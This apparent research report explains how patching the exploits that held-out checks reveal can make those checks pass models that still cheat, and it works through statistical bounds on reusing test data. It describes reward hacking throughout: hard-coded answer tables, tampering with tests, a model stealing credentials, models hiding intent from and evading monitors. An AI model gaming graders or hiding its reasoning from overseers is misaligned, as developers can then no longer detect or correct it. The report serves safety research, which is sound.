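# How patching the exploits a held-out check reveals can wear out the check

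## Held-out checks, exploits and the two loops of training

A held-out check is a test of an AI model's behaviour whose result doesn't affect the reward used to train the model. Developers use these checks to find out whether a model does the work they want or gets its reward in some other way. When a check reveals cheating, they change the training, retrain the model and repeat the check. Each change depends on what the check showed, so after enough rounds the developers may have fitted the training to the check without ever training the model on it, and the check could then pass a model that still cheats.

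### Reward and exploits

Language models first learn from large amounts of text. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI laboratories and at the firms that build training tasks for them, describe its parts. A task is an instruction together with a grader, often a program or another model, that scores each attempt. This score is the reward. The environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files and software those actions affect. After a batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

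A toy coding task shows how this can go wrong. The model has to write a program that counts the prime numbers below any given number. It can see three tests, which check that the program returns 4 for 10, 25 for 100 and 168 for 1,000. The reward is 1 if the program passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. A genuine solution works out which numbers are prime and counts them. An exploit stores the three answers in a table and returns 0 for every other input. Both earn a reward of 1, even though the exploit returns 0 for 50, when the correct answer is 15.

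Hard-coding the answers like this is an exploit, a way for a model to earn reward without doing the task as the developer intended. Using an exploit is called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly judges cheating in evaluations by the evaluator's intent. It holds that a solution that violates this intent spoils the measurement, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

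Coding tasks allow many other exploits. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting or editing the tests and ending the program early with a success status. Some exploits take a lot of work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents thirty large programming projects, and one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

Reinforcement learning rewards the table as readily as a genuine solution. Suppose the model writes sixteen programs for the prime-counting task, of which fifteen are genuine attempts with bugs and one is a table. A widely used family of algorithms compares attempts at the same task, so the update pushes the model towards the table, which scores best. Repeated updates like this can make a rare behaviour the usual one. In *Steering RL Training*, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, could earn its reward by replacing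 the function that ran its tests. Before training, it did so or tried to in 0.09% of cases. Within about 80 to 100 updates the exploit had become the model's usual behaviour, and the trained model used it 79% of the time.

Not every model that can cheat learns to. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on arithmetic puzzles that came with files the models could tamper with. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

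### The held-out check

The obvious defence is to write more tests and keep them from the model. In the toy task, a hidden test might check the number of primes below 50, which is 15, while the table returns 0. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) did this in *EvilGenie* with 154 hard programming problems. They removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a limit of ten, and did not tell the agents. Zhao and colleagues subtract the share of hidden tests that a program passes from the share of visible tests that it passes. This gap is zero for a complete and legitimate solution and can reach 100 percentage points for the prime table.

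However, hidden tests can flag honest attempts and miss reward hacking. On the 145 problems in *EvilGenie* with unambiguous instructions, two solutions by OpenAI's Codex agent passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. One was reward hacking and the other was an honest attempt that fell short. Three solutions by Anthropic's Claude Code used a shortcut that passed every test, including the hidden ones, because it happened to suit the distribution of the test cases. Khalifa and colleagues don't treat a hidden-test failure as proof of cheating, since an ordinary bug produces the same pattern.

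So the held-out check for the toy task also needs a review of the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. A reviewer who finds a table of answers in the program can tell that it is an exploit, not a bug. Some exploits will get past both the tests and the reviewer, and these make up the check's blind spot.

People can do the reviewing, but at scale developers hand much of it to a monitor, a system that scores a model's outputs, chain of thought or activations for misbehaviour. The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it produces that text. *Steering RL Training* compared four monitors. The first used the full set of correct tests. The second used the same tests, but the researchers deliberately reversed some of its verdicts to make it less accurate. The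 third was a language model that read each problem and response and returned 1 for reward hacking or 0 for none. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The researchers had trained it on examples of cheating and honest responses.

If a developer put the result of a good check straight into the reward, the prime table would get no reward and training would stop favouring it. But training would then favour anything that passed the visible tests, the hidden tests and the review, including a table disguised well enough for the reviewer to miss. The developer could no longer use the check to find out whether this had happened, because a pass would no longer be evidence from outside the training. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

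Researchers therefore keep some measurements out of training. Khalifa and colleagues rewarded their models for passing tests that the models could tamper with, and used the true correctness of each answer only for evaluation. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a lenient grader to supply the reward and a strict one only to audit. Developers of the largest models do something similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that its alignment evaluations share no tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training except where marked. Anthropic also tries not to reward or punish a model's chain of thought, because doing so may teach the model to hide how it actually reasons (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

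Whether a test is held out depends on how its results are used. The same hidden tests are a held-out check if researchers only look at the results, but part of the reward if the results are used to update the model's weights.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

The inner loop is the automatic part of training. The model attempts tasks, the grader scores the attempts, the algorithm updates the weights, and the cycle repeats without anyone deciding on individual updates. This loop can be fast. In *Steering RL Training*, a run of 200 updates took about three hours on four graphics processors.

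The inner loop sits inside an outer loop, the repeated cycle in which researchers train a model, check it, change the training and train again. In the outer loop, people make the decisions after seeing results. This work is routine in the industry. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a training environment against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on how to align early human-level AI systems, proposes a safety plan centred on the outer loop. Researchers audit a model during its later training, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They stop when the warning signs stop, or change plans if the attempts keep failing in the same way.

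Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers run one turn of the outer loop on coding tasks. They train a model on several thousand problems, then give it 1,000 new ones. When they run the hidden tests, 60 programs pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one. The researchers read the 60 transcripts and find that 20 of the programs have ordinary bugs. The other 40 are tables of answers that the model copied from the file of visible tests in its working folder.

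Next they look for the cause. Anthropic's essay suggests reading training logs, looking through the tasks and running the evaluations on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The aim is to fix the cause, not just mask the first symptom. In this case the logs show that tables first appeared in a group of environments where the model had access to the test file. The researchers move the file out of reach, so the model gets only a pass or fail result. They go back to a checkpoint from before the tables appeared, train again and repeat the check on another 1,000 problems. This time it flags 18 programs, all because of ordinary bugs.

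### Kinds of patch

Moving the test file was a patch. A patch is any change that researchers make to environments, rewards, data or filters because a check revealed an exploit. Patches differ in what they act on.

- Closing the loophole makes the exploit impossible or useless. Researchers can lock the test files, or draw new test inputs for every attempt so that a table of old answers fails.
- Removing the environment is cruder and needs less understanding of the fault. Anthropic did this in 2026 with about half of its computer-use environments, pending repairs.
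- Filtering drops flagged episodes, an episode being one attempt at a task, so that they have no effect on the weight update. Researchers can also filter the worked examples that a model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. When Khalifa and colleagues took the cheating examples out of such a set, about 1.2% of the total, reward hacking stayed near zero in the training that followed.
- A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged episode. Khalifa and colleagues paid 1 for an honest pass and 1 − p for a dishonest one, and tried values of p from 0.25 to 0.75.
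- Adding training examples teaches the behaviour that the developer wants in its place. These may be demonstrations in which a model admits that it could not solve a problem, or new environments in which cheating earns nothing.
- Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint discards the updates that taught the exploit. Unless something else changes as well, the model may simply learn it again, and when Anthropic threw away three days of training in February 2026 it also altered the environments.

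Developers combine these freely, and the boundaries between them aren't always clear. Some also change the instructions a model receives during training. They either forbid the exploit or, in a technique called inoculation prompting, explicitly permit it and remove the permission after training.

Filters and penalties leave the loophole open but change what the model learns from using it, so they need a way to detect cheating during training. Sometimes a simple rule is enough. In *Countdown-Code*, a model could cheat only by altering a file, so comparing the files before and after catches every case. Where no such rule exists, the developer needs a monitor, and the most readily available one may be the held-out check that found the exploit. Once the check's results determine which episodes count, or how much reward they get, it is part of the inner loop and no longer held out. Experiments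 have shown that models can learn to evade monitors used this way.

A careful developer avoids this by building a separate detector, or by closing the loophole and using no detector. The hidden tests and the transcript review are then never used to compute weight updates. They still influence training, because the researchers choose the patch after reading what the check flagged. If the check flagged different programs, they would write a different patch and get a different model.

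The second check in the worked example found no tables. The model may have learned to solve the problems, or it may have learned to write programs like one that Gabor and colleagues found among Claude Code's solutions. That program worked out the answer properly for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. If most of them do, a program like this can pass hidden tests as well as visible ones. It contains no table, so a reviewer who has spent weeks looking for tables could easily miss it.

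*Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that each pass through the loop applies some selection pressure against the checks, and that a model that comes through only after many passes may have been selected for evading them. The essay is still fairly hopeful. It considers it plausible that, with a wide range of well-built checks, developers could repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm to the checks, whereas with two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of rounds might be too many. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and they are very far apart. After several turns of the outer loop, a clean result could mean that the model has stopped cheating or that it now cheats only in ways the check does not recognise.

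## How a patch carries information from the check into the next model

A clean result after several rounds of patching can mislead even if the check was never part of the reward. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The check recognises some exploits and misses others.
2. Researchers choose their patches by what the check recognises.
3. Retraining still rewards any exploit that the patches leave open.
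4. Researchers stop patching once the check no longer flags anything.

A clean result on the held-out check is weaker evidence of honest work at the end of the patching loop than at the start.

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a similar argument about checks that are part of the reward. After training against a measure of good behaviour, a model usually scores well on it whether or not it behaves well, so applying the measure again reveals little. Researchers in the outer loop don't train on the measure, but changing the training in response to its results may have some of the same effect.

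### How secure the premises are

Premise 2, that patches follow the check, is true almost by definition. In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic noticed a model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn these habits again. They wouldn't have made those changes if nobody had noticed the habits. MacDermott's essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that using a detector to accept or reject models is much safer than training on it, but acknowledges that developers normally use the scores of earlier ideas to choose the next one.

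Stopping when the check no longer flags problems (premise 4) is also a matter of procedure. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this stopping rule. In April 2026, Anthropic applied something like it to single environments, returning flagged ones to training only after they were fixed and passed a new review. The premise fails if developers keep looking for problems by other means.

Premise 1 is nearly certain too, since no check is likely to recognise every exploit. Only measurement can show how many a check misses. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to score highly under simulated regulations, then asked it whether the strategies it had found were exploitative. The model flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average.

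Checks on much larger models also have gaps. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The model stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key in simulated security tests, but it appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. Anthropic also reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

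Premise 3 is only partly certain. A grader that rewards passing tests rewards every way of passing them, so the exploits that remain open still earn reward, but whether the model comes to use them is an empirical question. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that developers can't keep up by closing exploits one at a time, because longer and more complex tasks offer many more exploits and training searches for them more intensively every year.

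However the model responds to the patches, a clean result becomes weaker evidence that it isn't cheating. Once the patches have closed every exploit the check recognises, a model that still cheats must be using exploits the check doesn't recognise, so it will pass. The model's response to the patches determines how likely training is to produce such a model.

### Survival, rerouting and learning the check

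A check can go quiet on a cheating model through three mechanisms, and they are easy to confuse.

In the simplest case, patches close the exploits the check recognises and leave the rest open. If the model already used an unrecognised exploit in one episode out of ten, it can keep doing so without learning anything new.

In rerouting, the model switches from exploits the check detects to exploits the check misses. Suppose the model in the prime-counting task can no longer read the test file, so it can't build its table of answers. A program that really counts primes but has a bug still earns no reward, while any other trick that passes the visible tests earns as much as the table did. The model learns to switch from the training reward alone, so it would do the same if there were no check and someone had moved the file for another reason.

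The model can also learn features of the check itself if a patch adds something resembling the check to training, such as examples built like the check's scenarios or a penalty from a similar detector. The model may then behave well only in situations that look like the check, or disguise an old exploit so that it passes. Survival and rerouting don't require the model to learn anything about the check.

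After survival or rerouting, the check would still flag a table of answers if the model wrote one. If the model has learned to disguise its tables, the check's blind spot has grown to include an exploit it used to catch.

### An example with 100 exploits

Suppose a model cheats in 50% of episodes, using 100 exploits equally often, and the check recognises 80 of them. Each exploit accounts for 0.5% of episodes, so the check flags 40% of episodes. The researchers then patch those 80 exploits.

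With no rerouting, the other 20 exploits stay at 0.5% each and the model cheats in 10% of episodes. With full rerouting, those 20 rise to 2.5% each and the model still cheats in 50%. In general, if a share r of the displaced cheating moves to the surviving exploits, the model cheats in (10 + 40r)% of episodes, while the check reads 0% whatever the value of r.

The model can also end up cheating in fewer than 10% of episodes. A patch repairs the model when the model stops cheating, including in ways the check can't recognise. If the model also gives up the other 20 exploits, it cheats in 0% of episodes, which is the only case in which the check's reading is correct.

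The check stops recognising cheating because the researchers used it to choose which exploits to patch, not because of how many they patched. If they had patched 80 exploits at random, they would on average have closed 64 of the recognised exploits and 16 of the others. That would leave 16 recognised exploits and 4 others, so the check would still recognise 80% of the remaining cheating.

| Situation | Model cheats in | Check flags |
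|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 50% | 40% |
| The 80 recognised exploits patched, no rerouting | 10% | 0% |
| The 80 recognised exploits patched, full rerouting | 50% | 0% |
| 80 random exploits patched, no rerouting | 10% | 8% |
| 80 random exploits patched, full rerouting | 50% | 40% |

Bayes' rule gives the size of the loss. A clean result multiplies the odds that a model is honest by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier an honest model is than a cheating one to produce that result. If the check never flags honest work, an honest model is certain to pass ten episodes. Before the patches, the cheating model escapes a flag with probability 0.6 in each episode, so it passes all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Ten clean episodes therefore multiply the odds of honesty by about 165. After the patches, a cheating model always passes too, so the ratio is 1 and clean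 episodes don't change the odds, however many there are.

The patched model may still be a better bet than the old one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that a change in training can weaken a test and still improve the final odds, if it raises the odds before the test by a larger factor than it weakens the test. Patching does this if it repairs the model enough.

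### Rerouting and repair in experiments

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested rerouting directly, though on a small scale. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, and its only reward was the verdict of a second language model acting as judge. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never gave such answers unprompted, so they first taught it 14 kinds. They then calculated each kind's exposure, or how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 main runs where the model took up an exploit, the first kind it took up was the one with the highest exposure.

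Four repeated runs simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one kind of answer. In two of them, the rule blocked the kind the judge accepted most readily. The model had exploited a different kind in the original runs, and it exploited that kind again. In the other two, the rule blocked the exploit the model had used, and the model switched to a different one, with a delay of 10 updates in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300.

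The model rerouted quickly, but the researchers had taught it the alternative exploits beforehand. Without that training, it adopted no exploit within 300 updates. It also adopted none on easy problems, where honest answers often earn the reward and an exploit gains less. A patch is therefore most likely to cause rerouting when the model already uses a surviving exploit occasionally and the tasks are so hard that honest answers rarely earn the reward.

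Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found new exploits after they patched the reward itself. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model that predicts which reply a psychologist would prefer. The reward kept rising during training, while quality on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. Eventually, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". The researchers listed the habits that the reward model overvalued, built about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without them, and trained a new reward model on these plus the original 30,000. In training against the new reward model, quality again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were different. The two reward models were about equally accurate on test data, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

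*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) used an automated adversary to search for exploits in rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. After a first patch, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Further rounds of patching still raised accuracy from 0.506 to 0.533. These results show that many exploits remained, but because the adversary was searching for them, they don't show that a model in ordinary training would have found them.

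There is also evidence of repair. As Khalifa and colleagues raised the penalty for cheating on their arithmetic puzzles, the model also cheated less on two sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. However, their detector caught every case of cheating during training, so the model had no unrecognised exploit to move to.

Baldo and colleagues got an improvement with an imperfect detector. During training, a language model kept writing new penalties for the bad habits it found, and a judge applied them to every reply. On benchmarks that weren't part of the reward, the counselling model finished at 3.84, against 3.39 without penalties, and a model trained on creative writing finished at 60.8, against 56.0. The most common bad habits became rarer but didn't disappear.

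These experiments make it unlikely that r is always near 0 or always near 1. It probably varies with the model, the tasks and the patch, and a developer who sees only the held-out check can't measure it.

### What each kind of patch carries

A leak is any dependence of the next model on the held-out check that arises through the researchers' choices. Nearly every patch leaks in this sense, but some carry far more of the check into training than others. (Statisticians can put bounds on the amount.)

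Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint carries very little information into the next model, roughly when training went wrong. Removing an environment carries a yes-or-no judgment about it. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix in April 2026. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed a flag, so some of these judgments never reached the next model.

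Closing a loophole requires more detailed knowledge, because researchers have to understand the exploit to write the fix. But that knowledge stays with them, and the model is only given a task in which the exploit no longer works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two such fixes for coding tasks. The developers graded each submission in a separate environment, so the model's changes to its own environment couldn't affect the grader. They also removed later history from the code repositories because it could reveal the reference solution.

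Filtering passes information to the next model through a verdict on every episode. Suppose the model in the example is trained with a filter that misses the same kinds of cheats as the check. Out of every 100 episodes, the filter drops 40 and keeps 50 honest ones and 10 cheats that the check also misses. Training then reinforces those cheats. How often the filter runs also matters. Khalifa and colleagues point out that filtering the worked examples before reinforcement learning requires correct verdicts only once, on a fixed set.

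A penalty for flagged episodes is the patch most likely to teach a model about the detector, because it adds the detector's verdict on every episode to the training signal and rewards the model for avoiding a flag. The Beam developers used a penalty alongside their other fixes. A judge model examined each submission that passed the tests, and any it classed as a successful hack received no reward. OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the model hide its intent.

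Using a separate detector for the filter or the penalty helps only to the extent that it fails on different exploits from the held-out check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes the general point that what matters is how closely the failures of the proxies used in training match those of the proxies kept for evaluation.

A patch can give the model the finding in written instructions. Liu and colleagues added a rule to the prompt each time their model exploited a loophole, and continued for 100 rounds in five simulated settings. The model kept finding new loopholes throughout. Many of the rules banned only an exploit's visible form, so the model's later strategies often used the same mechanism while following the wording of the new rules.

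When a patch adds training examples, the amount of information it carries depends on how closely the examples resemble the check. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several sets of examples at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their check used honeypots, which are fictional dilemmas where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour on the check fell only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the check did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The researchers call such patches risky because they "reduce our ability to detect misalignment".

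Another set contained conversations, very unlike the honeypots, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations improved the check's result as much as training on a honeypot set 28 times the size, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Both sets were responses to the same finding, but only the honeypot transcripts brought the check's scenarios into training. The advice conversations added just the kind of judgement that the model had lacked.

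The model trained on honeypots may have learned to spot a test, or it may just have learned to behave well in a narrow range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Either way, a low score on the honeypots is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

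### Hard cases for the definition of a leak

The test for whether a patch leaks is whether the next model would have been different if the check had been different or had flagged something else. Three cases are difficult for this test.

The first is a general bug fix that the check prompted. Suppose the check flags copied tables of answers, and the researchers discover that the model can read far more of the machine than it should. They rebuild the whole environment, which also closes exploits the check would have missed. This is a leak, because they wouldn't have looked without the check's finding, but it can do a lot of good. If the rebuild closes 15 of the 20 unrecognised exploits in the example along with the 80 recognised ones, a model that doesn't reroute cheats in 2.5% of episodes instead of 10%. Even so, the rebuild doesn't restore the check, which still can't detect the five exploits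 that survive.

Next, suppose the team had already scheduled the fix when the check flagged the problem. If the finding changed neither the date nor the details of the fix, the next model would have been the same without it, so no information leaked from the check. A plan written before the check ran can establish this. Without one, it is hard to tell, since most fixes look obvious afterwards.

The check can lose its value even without a leak. If the people who harden the environments think about cheating the way the check's designers do, they will tend to close the exploits it recognises. The exploits they patch will then resemble the 80 recognised ones more than a random 80. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a related worry about drift, the gradual effect of modifying AI systems many times. It expects that drift might eventually exploit flaws in any fixed measure of alignment,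 much as reinforcement learning exploits flaws in a fixed reward model.

The last case is a researcher who knows the check's design but never runs it. Suppose someone who helped write the transcript reviewer's instructions now builds training environments. This person knows that the reviewer looks for tables, so they take special care to make tables useless. The next model then depends on the check, which makes this a leak even though nobody has shared a result. Counting how many times the team ran the check wouldn't reveal the leak, and keeping the results secret wouldn't prevent it. Anthropic's policy of keeping its alignment evaluations separate from its training partly prevents this kind of leak, but it doesn't cover what researchers remember.

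## How much repeated use of a check can leak

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. An analyst who tests an idea on held-out data, revises it based on the result and tests it again on the same data is also running an outer loop. Adaptive data analysis is the study of how inaccurate such a test can become when earlier results influence later attempts.

### Why a test set stops being fresh

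Suppose a test consists of 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers came from coin flips, so nobody can expect to score better than 50%. A contestant submits 400 random answer sheets and learns each score. About half of them score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and builds a final sheet by taking their majority vote on each question. Each sheet in the vote was right slightly more often than wrong on these questions, and the vote adds up the small advantages. The final sheet scores about 57% on the test but would score about 50% on new questions.

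Blum and Hardt (2015) use this attack in *The Ladder* to show how badly a leaderboard can mislead. With k submissions and n questions, the attack inflates the score by an amount that grows as √(k/n). The first 400 scores were fair estimates, and only the last one is misleading, because the contestant used the earlier scores to build that answer sheet.

The same thing can happen to an analyst who isn't trying to game the check. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. The analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50% because no attribute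 actually predicted the label.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three sources of error in a loop like this. Picking the best of several candidates favours the lucky ones. Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one gives a wrong result. Both would happen even with new test data in every round, and standard corrections for multiple tests deal with them. The third source, adaptive dependence, comes only from reuse. Later candidates are built on what earlier ones revealed about the test set, so they are no longer independent of the test cases. A team that keeps revising its environments until the same 50 prompts come back clean is exposed to all three.

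### Limiting what each query reveals

The most reliable remedy is to collect new test cases for every round, which can be expensive. Two methods from 2015 instead let an analyst reuse one set for more rounds by restricting what the analyst learns from it.

The first is the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues. The analyst never sees the held-out data and can only send queries to an algorithm, which works as follows:

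1. It computes the average score on the held-out data and compares it with the average on the training data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knew.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

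The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single test case can influence an answer much. The number of queries it can answer safely grows exponentially with the number of test cases, as long as the number of large disagreements grows more slowly than the square of the number of cases. In the simulation with random labels, the same analyst no longer overfitted when using this algorithm, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to 0.04.

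In the prime-counting task, the training score could be the share of programs that pass the visible tests, and the held-out score could be the share that also pass the hidden tests. A query uses none of the budget when the two scores agree. But exploits make the scores disagree, so the budget shrinks fastest when the check is most useful to a developer looking for them.

The Ladder, the method that Blum and Hardt propose for competition leaderboards, publishes a new rounded score only if a submission beats the best score so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, the published score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. A contestant who submits 400 sheets of coin-flip answers would learn almost nothing from most of them.

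In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows as the cube root of log(k)/n, while an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √(k/n). In simulated attacks on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The two leaderboards were almost the same because the contestants had hardly overfitted.

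### The description-length bound

The Ladder works because a short message can't say much about a large test set. Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a general theorem, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give it in a convenient form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

For a held-out check, the symbols mean the following:

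- The gap is the difference between the share of cases the check flags in its sample and the share it would flag over all the cases it could draw.
- n is the number of test cases, which must be independent draws from the same source.
- M is the number of different messages that the check could have sent the researchers by this point.
- δ is the risk that the bound fails, for example 0.05.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

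The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result. If the researchers choose a model before drawing the test cases, the probability that its gap exceeds some value ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Suppose everything else that affects the next model is fixed, including the training data, the random seeds and the way the researchers respond to each message. Each possible message then leads to exactly one model, so at most M models can result, and the test cases affect only which one does. The probability that any of these models has a gap above ε is at most M times the limit for a single model, or 2Me^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

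This argument holds whatever the researchers intend and however clever they are. The margin grows slowly with feedback because M appears inside a logarithm. One more bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, doubles M but adds only 0.69 to ln(2M/δ). Halving the margin takes four times as many test cases.

### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues apply the bound to a stricter version of the Ladder, which tells the researcher only whether the new model beat the best so far. They use a test set of 5,000 cases, allow 50 queries, and stop after 7 improvements. They divide a total risk of 0.05 equally among the 7 improvements, so δ is about 0.007 for each.

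The first model always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. Its message is therefore certain in advance, so M is 1 and the margin is √(5.63/10,000), or about 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh improvement, the researcher has learned which 6 of the other 49 queries were improvements. There are 13,983,816 possibilities, so after up to 50 rounds of feedback the margin is √(22.09/10,000), or about 4.7 points, only about double the first margin.

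A safety check with handwritten scenarios might have 50 cases rather than 5,000. With a hundredth as many cases, both margins are ten times as wide, or about 24 and 47 points.

These margins hold for any flag rate, but the patching loop usually ends with a rate of zero, where Bertran and colleagues' tighter version of the bound is more informative. If the check flags nothing, the true flag rate is at most 1 − e^(−L/n), where L = ln(2M/δ). The table gives both kinds of limit for their budget of 50 queries and 7 improvements.

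| Test cases | Margin at first improvement | Margin at seventh | Highest true flag rate after a clean result, first | Highest true flag rate after a clean result, seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 7.5 points | 14.9 points | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 23.7 points | 47.0 points | 10.7% | 35.7% |

A team that gets a clean result on the same 50 cases at its seventh improvement can rule out only flag rates above about 36%. Much of this uncertainty comes from the small sample. Even the first model, which was built without feedback from the check, could have a flag rate of almost 11%, but reusing the cases more than triples that limit. Reducing the general margin at the seventh improvement to 10 percentage points would take about 1,100 cases.

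### Richer feedback

Researchers who patch exploits want to know much more than whether the flag rate fell. In the coding example at the start of the report, they tested 1,000 programs and 60 failed a hidden test. Identifying those 60 alone takes about 320 bits. If the researchers then retested on the same 1,000 problems, the margin would be about 34 points, compared with about 5 points if the first check had returned only "pass" or "fail". Reading the 60 transcripts would add many thousands of bits and make the bound too loose to be useful.

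In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) calculates how quickly this happens in an automated loop. Language models had about ten rounds to speed up programs, which were scored on a handful of test configurations. With three configurations and one bit of feedback per round, the margin is wider than the whole range of possible scores. Narrowing it to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations with the same feedback, or about 67,000 if the models receive full numerical scores.

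*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when a benchmark reports several criteria at once, the test set needed to reuse it reliably can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Checks for misbehaviour often report many criteria, such as separate rates for deception, sabotage and reward hacking.

All these figures are upper bounds. A margin of 34 points means the theory can't rule out an error that large, but the actual error may be far smaller.

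### How much overfitting happens in practice

The largest study of the question, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), found very little overfitting. It examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end. If they had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be better than their private ones.

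The two scores almost always agreed closely. The most popular of the competitions scored by accuracy had more than 35,000 submissions and showed no large difference between the two scores. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the differences were somewhat larger but typically below one percentage point. A sensitive statistical test found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions.

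Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had noticeably larger gaps. In one, the organisers hadn't split the data randomly. Three had very small test sets, with 90 cases in one public part and 100 and 209 in two private parts. The fifth had about 4,000 test cases, all from brain recordings of only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as evidence of overfitting through reuse, because small samples are noisy even without reuse. They suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

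Safety checks tend to resemble the outliers. A check with fifty handwritten scenarios is smaller than any of these test sets. A check with 5,000 prompts may be no better if a language model generated them all from ten templates, because prompts from the same template will tend to succeed or fail together. The n in the bound is the number of independent cases, which for this check may be closer to ten than to 5,000.

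Well-known image benchmarks have also remained useful after years of reuse. Models' accuracy fell by 3–15% on new test sets built for CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on those built for ImageNet. However, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to differences between the old and new images, and little of it to reuse. Models that did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones too.

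Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for these results. Analysts who respond only when a new model is clearly better than the last are in effect applying the Ladder themselves, so they ignore most of the noise in the scores. The result about multiple criteria limits this explanation, because someone who watches many measures at once receives more information even when responding only to clear gains.

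### Short prompts and one-bit feedback

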